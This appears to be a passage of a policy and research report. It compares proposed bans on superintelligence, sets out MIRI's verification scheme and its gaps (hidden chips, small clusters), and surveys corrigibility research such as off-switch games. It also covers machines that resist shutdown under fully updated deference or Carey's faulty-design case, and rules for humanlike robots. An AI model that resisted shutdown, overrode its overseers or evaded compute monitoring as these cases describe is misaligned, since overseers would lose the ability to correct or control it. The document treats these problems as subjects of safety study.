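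### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This definition is stricter than the American one, since a machine that fell short at a single task would not meet it. But the definition has little effect on what the agreement restricts, because the limits on training and research apply long before anyone builds superintelligence.

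Its limits on training work in bands:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a system at all.

The upper limit in MIRI's agreement is a tenth of the American threshold. It stays in force until the parties change it, whereas the American threshold determines which systems the pause covers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A company could train another model of either size during the American pause, unless it had a forbidden precursor ability, but not under MIRI's agreement. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and because algorithms will have improved by the time any agreement takes effect.

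The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would help someone evade the checks. It is meant to allow exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

The penalties fall mainly on countries. They begin with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them, while those that joined might get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The stronger measures remain vague, even though threatening to disrupt a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

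### Three machines under the three texts

The table below shows the differences using particular machines. The 2023 model took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly as many as GPT-4.

| Machine | American bill | British draft | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse humanoid with ordinary software | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| The 2023 model | Can apparently stay in use, but nobody may retrain or fine-tune it during the pause | Legal, unless someone works on a listed skill | Can stay in use, but nobody may train another |
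| System that designs its successors | Forbidden at any size | Forbidden unless a person approves each material stage in advance | New research and large training runs forbidden, but existing systems are harder to stop |

The humanoid is legal everywhere because it does a narrow job and needs no enormous training run. Giving it silicone skin and a human face would not change that. A program that designed such robots could face tighter restrictions than the robots themselves. One of the four skills in the British draft is developing high-risk technology, which includes robotic systems capable of causing physical harm. A heavy humanoid that could fall on someone might fit that description, so a program that designed one with little human direction might have the forbidden skill.

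The 2023 model is a good test of the American definition. It could write essays, translate and program at a level many people would struggle to match, so it might have counted as a superintelligence under the September 3 summary, though hardly anyone would claim that it exceeded people in most domains. During the pause it would nevertheless count as an advanced system, because its training used twice the threshold. It would still count as one years later, when much smaller models might be far more capable.

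The drafts are strictest about systems that design their successors, which come closest to what supporters of a ban fear. Casar told reporters that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That ban applies regardless of the compute threshold, so a developer could not avoid it by using a small model.

The British draft tries to set a more exact boundary. The offence applies if the system chooses or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of AI research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Anthropic's current practice shows how hard this would be to apply. Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, with a person supervising. If the supervisor approves each plan before Claude starts work, the practice seems legal. If she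 only reviews the results, it could be a crime carrying a possible life sentence. A company could also satisfy the law by having staff approve hundreds of plans they barely read.

MIRI's agreement has a different difficulty with this machine because it mostly controls training. It was meant to stop development before AI could automate much of AI research, since governments would then have to control existing systems too. Anthropic's figures suggest that the time to stop it that early is already running out.

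### How inspectors would check

MIRI's plan for verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement, depends on a convenient fact about current AI. The most capable systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would therefore begin with the chips:

1. Police and intelligence agencies find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, mandatory reports, informants and surprise inspections.
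2. Inspectors record new chips as they leave the factories, so that nobody can smuggle them away.
3. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors at the facility check whether the chips are running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones. For permitted training runs, they also check that the developer uses only approved methods.
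5. Governments interview AI researchers and protect whistleblowers, to find out whether anyone is doing forbidden research.

The United States and China could run their own checks, since neither would trust the other's word. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, because tamper-proof monitoring devices inside the chips are still in early development.

Chips that companies bought before the agreement are a serious weakness. New chips will soon outnumber them, but a secret project may need only a small share of the world's total. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's theoretical maximum in low-precision arithmetic. A thousand hidden chips, worth roughly $31 million at the same price, would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days and could repeat the 2023 model's training in nearly eight months. A government could easily afford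 that many, and they could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

The exemption for small groups of chips leaves another gap. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about a week to pass 10²² operations, the point at which a developer needs approval, but two years to reach 10²⁴. So an inspector who found every large cluster would still miss some training that the agreement is supposed to monitor. Developers might also link several groups of 16 in different buildings over the internet, though slow connections would make this harder.

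Research would be harder still to detect, since someone can work out a better algorithm on paper. Scher and colleagues find it reassuring that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Intelligence agencies could keep track of that many people, but they would be watching scientists who have done nothing wrong. Interviews would probably uncover a large secret programme, because many people would know about it, but would probably miss three people working together.

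### Why better algorithms weaken a threshold

A compute threshold limits how much computation goes into a system, but the danger comes from what the system can do. According to the estimate MIRI uses, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

Take the abilities that developers can get from 10²⁵ operations today. After *t* years they would need only 10²⁵/3ᵗ:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Position under MIRI's limits |
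|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | Forbidden |
| 2.1 | 10²⁴ | At the edge of the ban |
| 6.3 | 10²² | At the edge of what needs no approval |

In a little over six years, 16 chips could produce in a week a model that now requires a training run at the American threshold. This estimate is based on the average pace of past progress and could be well off. But even at half that pace on a logarithmic scale, the same change would take less than thirteen years. MIRI's researchers expect a halt to last for decades.

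The American bill allows for this by having the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. To keep up with the estimated trend, the secretary would have to cut it by two-thirds each time, from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the law and create more opponents of it. Secretaries seem more likely to raise the threshold under pressure from industry than to keep cutting it.

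Developers can also improve a model without more training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o-series models did this, and Scher and colleagues count it among the early signs that training compute could become a poorer guide to ability. The two bills therefore supplement or replace the threshold with bans on particular abilities, and MIRI's agreement does so with limits on research. Applying these rules takes judgement, which lawyers can dispute more easily than a number anyone can check.

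### The Lords debate on enforcement

When the House of Lords debated Lord Hunt's call for a moratorium in January 2026, Lord Markham objected that a country that stopped alone would fall behind, and that even a terrorist group could hide a superintelligence project.

MIRI's researchers agree with Markham about stopping alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by America and China without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before another country did. A British halt would gain even less than an American one. But Lord Hunt was asking for an international moratorium, so this argument applies more to the American bill's domestic pause than to the motion Markham was answering.

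His claim about hiding is too strong for now. A terrorist group with a thousand stolen chips could train a model that was ordinary by 2026 standards, but only with rare expertise. A hundred thousand chips would make a more serious project, but they would cost about $3 billion and use as much electricity as a large town, which satellites and power companies would notice. A government could manage this more easily than a terrorist group, especially if it disguised the project as a commercial data centre. If algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate, Markham's fear will become realistic within a decade. That is a reason to start early and restrict research as well as chips, but also to doubt that any moratorium could last for decades.

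### The chances of becoming law

The British government refused to back Sobel's bill. It says a ban is not the "right approach", although it is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, because they get so little parliamentary time. If Sobel's bill matters, it will probably be as a source of clauses for a later government bill, which could include the power to test systems in secret or to order a temporary halt without including the definition of superintelligence.

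The American bill looked equally hopeless when its sponsors introduced it, because Republicans controlled Congress. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. On November 3, Democrats won both chambers. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, urged her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

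Both bills were still in committee after the election. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January. It is unclear how many Democrats would vote for it. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres during the midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones, but that voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those results may therefore not reflect support for banning superintelligence.

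President Trump is the larger obstacle. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and he could veto the bill, which supporters could override only with two-thirds of both chambers. He has also directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. If the bill passed, the government would use almost the same term for ordinary AI, such as spam filters, and for what the bill makes a serious crime.

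MIRI's agreement is further from adoption than either bill. MIRI concedes that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it, and proposes starting with smaller steps that build confidence and make projects more transparent. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a similar step when President Xi visited Washington in September. He wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". This would not forbid either country to build superintelligence, but it could give both some practice in letting inspectors in.

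## Designing machines that defer to people

A moratorium on superintelligence gains time, but people still have to use it to work out how to control such a machine. Much of the research aims at "corrigible" machines, which cooperate when people try to correct them or switch them off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a machine that isn't corrigible to a crafty employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to stop his company from firing him.

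### Why fixed rules fail

Rules such as Asimov's Three Laws would be the simplest way to control a robot, but Asimov built his plots on the laws' loopholes and contradictions. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* lists four kinds of criticism from the AI theorist J. Storrs Hall: armies and companies would have reasons not to install the laws, the laws are too simple for the real world, robots might take them too far and start protecting humanity as a whole, and the laws are unfair to robots.

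The essay's examples show why simplicity is a problem. Suppose a gunman is about to shoot someone, and a robot can stop him only by shooting him. The First Law forbids the robot both to injure the gunman and to let the victim come to harm, so the robot breaks the law whatever it does. A faster computer would not resolve this conflict. The gunman may be a police officer and the victim may be about to kill other people, so the robot must judge whose harm matters more. Even a robot babysitter deciding whether a child may have ice cream must weigh nutrition, the child's mood and the parents' wishes.

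Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, add that a machine smarter than people could bypass simple rules if it chose to. They also criticize machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines, and complain that most papers in the field only argue about which school of ethics to install. A machine might pass a "moral Turing test" by correctly predicting people's answers to moral questions and still have no motive to act on those answers.

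Installing the wrong theory could be disastrous. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences by altering people's brains so that they want only what is easy to provide. The New Atlantis points out that philosophers have argued about the right theory for more than two thousand years, and that programmers are unlikely to settle the question before philosophers do.

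Yampolskiy and Fox would rather build machines that provably keep human-friendly values, even while redesigning themselves. Such machines would also keep any mistakes in those values, so the research that follows leaves the machine unsure of what people want.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person and a robot working together. Researchers now call their model an assistance game. It works like this:

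1. The person has preferences, which the model represents by a quantity θ. She knows θ and the robot doesn't, though both know how likely each value of θ was at the start.
2. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

The robot's only goal is therefore to serve the person's preferences, which it has to learn. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, rather than copy her and want coffee itself.

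The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that started with no idea of her tastes would probably take this as a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items but shows the robot that she values them almost equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, which is worth 3.2 more to her than the 90 paperclips.

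### A worked off-switch case

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea to ask when a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot considering an action can take it immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

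Now suppose she makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. She allows a good action 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. In general, deferring is worth 6 − 14*ε*, where *ε* is her error rate. If her error rate is above about 43%, that value is negative, and the robot does better to switch itself off.

The result changes if the robot is more confident. The second column below raises the chance of +10 to 0.95:

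| Robot's choice | Chance of +10 is 0.6 | Chance of +10 is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time | 1.8 | 6.35 |

The confident robot overrides the person who errs 30% of the time because acting has an expected value of 8.5 and asking her has an expected value of only 6.35. It would defer only to someone who erred less than about 9.5% of the time. A robot would defer to her only if it put the chance of a good outcome between about 46% and 82%.

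A flat error rate is a simplification, because in the original model people err less often when more is at stake. For example, someone might block the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −20 action only 12% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 3.4 in the first column and 6.8 in the second, so the confident robot still overrides her.

For beliefs that follow a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option:

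Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about the action's value, μ is the average value the robot expects, E[π′] is how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only if the person can tell good actions from bad ones. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler alone to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

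### What deference depends on

The worked case suggests that a machine will keep deferring only if its uncertainty lasts and is well founded. A machine that doubts everything has no idea what people want, so it can't propose anything useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A robot that is too confident has less reason to let a fallible person switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

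Deferring also makes sense only if asking causes little disruption or delay. Suppose interrupting the person reduces the payoff by 1.5. At a 0.95 chance of success, deferring to her is then worth 8, even if she never errs, while acting without her is worth 8.5. A machine that works much faster than people would lose a lot of time waiting for each answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, without trying to infer what people prefer.

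One of the most damaging criticisms comes from Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which considers a machine whose programmers made a mistake. In his example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, depending on her preferences, and a sign error has a 10% chance of making the machine score the −50 as +54. When she orders the faulty machine to shut down, it learns something about her preferences, but the action scores higher than shutting down whatever they are, so it ignores her. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she could gain in the game even if everything went well.

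A shutdown command that the machine cannot refuse restores an average gain of 0.9, but only if the machine can't find a way around it. Carey argues that people need an off switch mainly when the design has gone wrong, while the proof that the machine will respect the switch assumes that the design is right. Some researchers think occasional disobedience could be good, since people give mistaken orders, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is "a feature" or "a bug". Disobedience can help only when the machine's picture of human preferences is roughly correct.

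### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that a machine with a source of information other than the person at the switch may disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI developed a version of this objection called "fully updated deference", which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains with paperclips. Suppose a machine's designers meant it to learn human preferences, but the only possibilities it considers are that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the switch. The machine can now infer that blue was wrong. By its own standards, it does better to resist, find out which of the other two is right, and make as many of those as possible than to let her switch it off.

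The same essay includes replies from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original papers and founded the research centre behind them. He says the example works only because the designers gave every other human preference a probability of zero. In his view, a machine that initially allowed for other preferences would act cautiously and ask permission. Even if its final estimate were slightly wrong and people got only 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

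Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects useful answers, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently write down would leave the machine's best estimate far from what they value. That prediction is unproven, and Russell is right that the paperclip machine had an unusually bad start. But Russell's 99.9% measures how much value people get, so his last reply is true almost by definition, and nobody has shown that designers can make the error that small.

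### Machines that know more than people

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a machine with perfectly good intentions may sometimes bypass even a perfectly rational person. Russell is one of the authors. In their example, someone wants to delete files and knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has obtained works on the old system or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

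| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can base her decision only on which operating system she has. Her best policy is to refuse on the old one and agree on the new one, which yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking, because the worst result is a mild failure, and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking her.

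If the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, she can make every decision without any loss. But Garber and colleagues show that adding a limited ability to communicate, or giving the person more information, can make the machine defer less often. This is a problem for superintelligent machines, which would probably know far more than they could explain.

A machine can also have good information and still lack permission to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes a mandate from an inferred preference. An assistant may correctly infer that its owner would be happier if he sold his house, but that doesn't authorise it to sell the house. Assistance games don't represent this distinction separately unless the owner's preferences include a wish for machines to ask permission.

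### What people want

The model also assumes that each person has one consistent set of preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) discusses Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If he is right, then when someone is torn between a career and caring for a parent, there may be no correct relative weights for the machine to discover. Making the machine more uncertain wouldn't solve this, because all the answers it was considering would be wrong.

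*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) suggests a partial repair, which is to let people answer that they can't compare two options and have the machine learn from that too. Developers often train chatbots by making people choose the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare them may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine will treat this as an error. In the paper's worked case, a higher apparent error rate makes the machine less willing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if people are only partly rational, a machine must represent its own uncertainty explicitly, rather than rely on a single best guess, to stay under their supervision.

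Serving several people creates a different difficulty, because each can gain by misleading the machine. Someone who slightly prefers a warm office might act as if she were freezing so that the robot turns the heating up. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study how far people are discouraged from doing this when misleading the robot requires acting against their own preferences, for example by sitting in an overheated office while it watches. They propose a way to combine people's preferences through shared control, but theorems about voting rule out a perfect method.

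### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Some researchers would rather build obedience in directly than hope that uncertainty produces it. Benavoli and colleagues discuss philosopher Elliott Thornley's impossibility result. A machine that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly, and a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Simply adding a reward for obedience therefore doesn't work. If obeying a shutdown command is worth 100 points and finishing the task is worth 150, the machine evades the command.

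Their solution is to make shutting down infinitely more important than the task whenever a person orders it. The machine first discards every option that evades the command, then compares the rest by how well they do the job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for a version of Garber's game, using a small set of built-in safety goals. These designs don't need the machine to stay uncertain about what people want.

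Giving obedience absolute priority creates a problem that a finite reward for obedience doesn't. In practice, actions usually change only the probability of obeying, so a machine that put obedience first might spend all day checking its microphone to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a command. Designers would have to tell it which risks to ignore, and that would require some of the judgement the rule was meant to replace.

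Paul Christiano's idea, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, relies on training instead. Developers would reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, hoping that deference becomes a stable habit. This is closer to how companies make AI today, but whether it works has to be tested on trained models.

### From equations to working assistants

Assistance games began as mathematics, and for years researchers could solve only tiny ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cut the computing time exponentially and allowed for people who act imperfectly. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier games still typically had about ten possible preferences or fewer and took place on small grids. *AssistanceZero* describes an assistant for a Minecraft-like building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is the best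 evidence that the method can work at scale. But misunderstanding a person's plan in a building game does little harm, and the assistant has no real opportunity to deceive anyone or resist shutdown.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for cases in which one step resolves the robot's uncertainty, but notes that the general calculation is still too slow to do while a robot is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. These methods are guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best possible result, and the paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, under a standard assumption in computer science. An assistant might do much better in practice, but a 63% guarantee is unlikely to reassure people worried about extinction.

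The assistance game has been partly tested as a method for helping people with limited tasks, but it remains a proposal for controlling superintelligence.

### Cooperation among many parties

In an assistance game, the machine has no interests except the person's. Real machines will also deal with strangers, rival companies and each other. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research programme for these cases, based on four things that help parties cooperate when their interests only partly align.

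Two delivery robots meeting in a narrow corridor illustrate understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding lets each robot predict where the other is going. Communication lets one signal that it will wait, and commitment makes the signal believable, perhaps because the robot cannot break a promise. Institutions are the shared rules and reputations that make this cooperation routine, such as a rule that the robot with the lighter load gives way.

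Commitment matters most for the debate about bans, because better ways to make promises believable would also help two states that would each pause if the other did.

This is a research programme, but researchers have tested parts of it in games. Meta's Cicero system, announced in 2022, negotiated in plain English in the board game Diplomacy and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league. Diplomacy also rewards players who drop their allies at the right moment, so success in the game is mixed evidence that a system is cooperative. Dafoe and colleagues themselves warned that the same skills can help some parties collude against others, and that an agent able to commit to promises can also commit to threats. In 2025 a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and colleagues listed collusion among the main dangers when many AI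 systems work together.

### Hinton's mother and child

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, has also proposed a way to live with it. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he suggested giving machines "maternal instincts" so that they would look after people as a mother looks after her baby. He has argued that such a machine could switch off this instinct but would not want to.

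Hinton's idea would leave people in the position of a baby, and a mother doesn't defer to her baby. She ignores many of its demands, much as the driverless car ignores the toddler. The idea could suit someone who expects people to lose control anyway, but not someone who wants a ban in order to keep control.

When an interviewer asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". Balogh (2026) made a first attempt in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, but made the machine the child instead of the mother, arguing that it must learn to care before it can look after anyone. He built a small simulated world in which people get thirsty and a "child" network can either bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. A "mother" network stops harmful actions and teaches the child to score how acceptable each action is for the person affected.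 After the mother leaves, a built-in veto blocks low-scoring actions.

In one situation the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline. Doing its own task first would harm nobody immediately, but would leave the child too little time to replace the water and serve it. The veto therefore allows the child only to replace the water at once. In a further experiment, the child also had to choose its words. Protected networks completed 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm across 486 episodes.

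The experiment supports less of Hinton's proposal than those figures suggest. The guarantees hold only if the model of the world is correct and the child's own learning can't alter the veto. Hinton's argument needs the child to choose to keep the mechanism, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would. He does prove that if a learner's goal and inputs take no account of what happens to other people, changing the definition of harm doesn't change what it learns. Care therefore has to come from outside the machine's own goal. Hinton's proposal has so far been tested only once, in a toy world.

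### Values that develop together

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 pause letter, and his colleagues propose that human and AI values should develop together. They reject the assumption that people already have the right values and machines need only learn them. People would still oversee the machines from outside and make the final decisions. The machines would also develop something like self-awareness, self-reflection and empathy, so they could work out what others need without a rule for every case.

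Zeng's group has tested a small part of this. Its 2024 experiment used a simulated world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child drowning inside. The agents learned to predict how their actions would affect others and to weigh a rescue against damage to their surroundings. The experiment didn't test whether human and machine values can develop together, which remains a proposal.

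Zeng's proposal also has a difficulty that the assistance game tries to avoid. If people's values are supposed to change through contact with machines, someone has to distinguish real improvement from successful manipulation. The people whose values have changed can't do this by themselves, because they would probably approve in either case. The proposal leaves the final decision to people, but a sufficiently persuasive machine could influence that decision without disobeying it.

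## Rules for living with humanlike machines

People grow fond of robots that can barely hold a conversation, and a human face or voice probably makes attachment easier, so roboticists and lawmakers have written rules for humanlike machines. These rules would make sense even if no machine ever improved itself. Legal scholars have also begun to ask whether artificial agents should be able to own property or sue.

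### Whether a robot should look like a machine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, wants limits on how lifelike a robot may look, even if it works as a companion or carer. He told Popular Science (2015) that it is deceptive to build a robot that looks human "but is not much smarter than a washing machine". He thinks people can't help treating machines as human, so they may become attached to something that can't return their affection.

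He objects to robots that look more intelligent than they are. A more intelligent android would be less deceptive in this sense, but much more alarming to anyone who fears the singularity. Ishiguro's Geminoid is an unusual case because a person controls it remotely, so visitors who think they are talking to a human mind are right.

Winfield appealed to principles that he and other British researchers drafted in 2010. The text, *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), asks designers not to exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and to make a robot's "machine nature" transparent. It allows a robot to give the impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who deals with it can find out what it is, and suggests a visible bar code or a public register. An android with flawless silicone skin might therefore comply if it had a bar code on its neck. This is milder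 than the account in Popular Science, which says the principles require a robot's appearance to expose its mechanical form.

The group found this rule the hardest to word. It intended all five rules to inform debate, not to become law. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that nobody had asked the meeting for a document, but that the academics wanted something to show for their time. The principles still ended up in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots.

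Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, asks whether the rule describes the nature of robots correctly. *Robot transparency, trust and utility* argues that a robot can reveal its machine nature and still engage people emotionally. If so, a designer may not have to choose between honesty and comfort.

Karl MacDorman, who studies human-robot interaction at Indiana University, thinks the benefits of humanlike robots may justify a little deception. Robotic pets have lifted the mood of older people in Japan and reduced their stress. He suggests that an android could likewise relieve the isolation that may worsen dementia, delirium and depression. He agrees that humanlike robots could interfere with people's social instincts, but he considers that risk acceptable for someone whose alternative is crippling loneliness.

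### What companion robots have achieved in trials

One of the largest trials gives MacDorman limited support. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested PARO, a furry robotic seal that moves and responds to touch, in a study of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes gave residents a working PARO for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. Others gave them a PARO with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest continued their usual care.

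In video recordings, residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received only their usual care. But the groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. The working robot probably made the sessions more enjoyable without changing how residents behaved for the rest of the week.

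PARO also looks like a seal rather than a person, so the trial shows that a robot can give some comfort without the deception that worries Winfield. To justify an android, MacDorman would need evidence that a human face adds some benefit. No trial of similar size seems to have compared an android with a robotic animal.

The evidence on humanlike software is more worrying. In a 2025 experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round.

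### The campaign against sex robots

The clearest dispute between banning androids and redesigning them began in September 2015, when the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson helped to launch the Campaign Against Sex Robots. Her argument went roughly like this:

1. In prostitution, the buyer treats the seller as a thing and ignores what she wants.
2. Makers of sex robots copy this relationship, since the robot wants nothing and its owner decides everything.
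3. Using such a robot will make people more likely to treat women and children in the same way.
4. So nobody should make them.

Kate Devlin, a computer scientist who later wrote *Turned On* (2018), replied that a ban was premature. She also disliked machines that imitate a pornographic idea of a woman, but she saw this as a reason to design sex robots differently, since they don't need to look like women, or like people at all. She also thought such machines might help people who are lonely or have sexual difficulties.

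Richardson's argument depends heavily on its third step, a causal claim. In a 2018 review, the doctors Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley looked for studies of how sex robots affect health and found none, so there was no direct evidence for either the claimed harm or the claimed therapeutic benefit. Richardson could reply that the relationship is degrading even if it has no further effects. But that would be a moral objection to what someone does in private with a machine, which is a weaker basis for a criminal law.

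Devlin and Richardson disagree less about androids than it first appears. Devlin's preferred machine might be a soft, abstract device that responds to touch, with none of the human features Richardson objects to. A ban on only lifelike sex robots would still let Devlin build this device and would be easier to enforce than a ban on every sexual machine, though customers who want a human likeness would probably buy one abroad.

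Lawmakers have set the strictest rules for products that hardly anyone defends. In 2019 Florida made it a crime to sell or possess obscene dolls that look like children, and the law would presumably also cover a doll with a motor and a voice. It bans a humanlike body because of what the likeness is for, regardless of the doll's intelligence.

### Laws on disclosure and dependence

Most lawmakers have preferred disclosure to bans on humanlike appearance. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the act has also forbidden AI that exploits someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. In California, since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots have had to disclose that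 the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

China's rules on humanlike AI services are more detailed. Five government bodies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026) includes these duties:

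| Situation | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Any use | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI, and stop promptly when the user asks to leave |
| Two hours of continuous use, and every two hours after that | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Signs of excessive dependence | Show a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the conversation |
| Clear risk of suicide, or serious financial loss | Intervene, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
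| User is a minor | Offer no virtual relatives or partners, and get a parent's or guardian's consent for other humanlike services if the child is under 14 |

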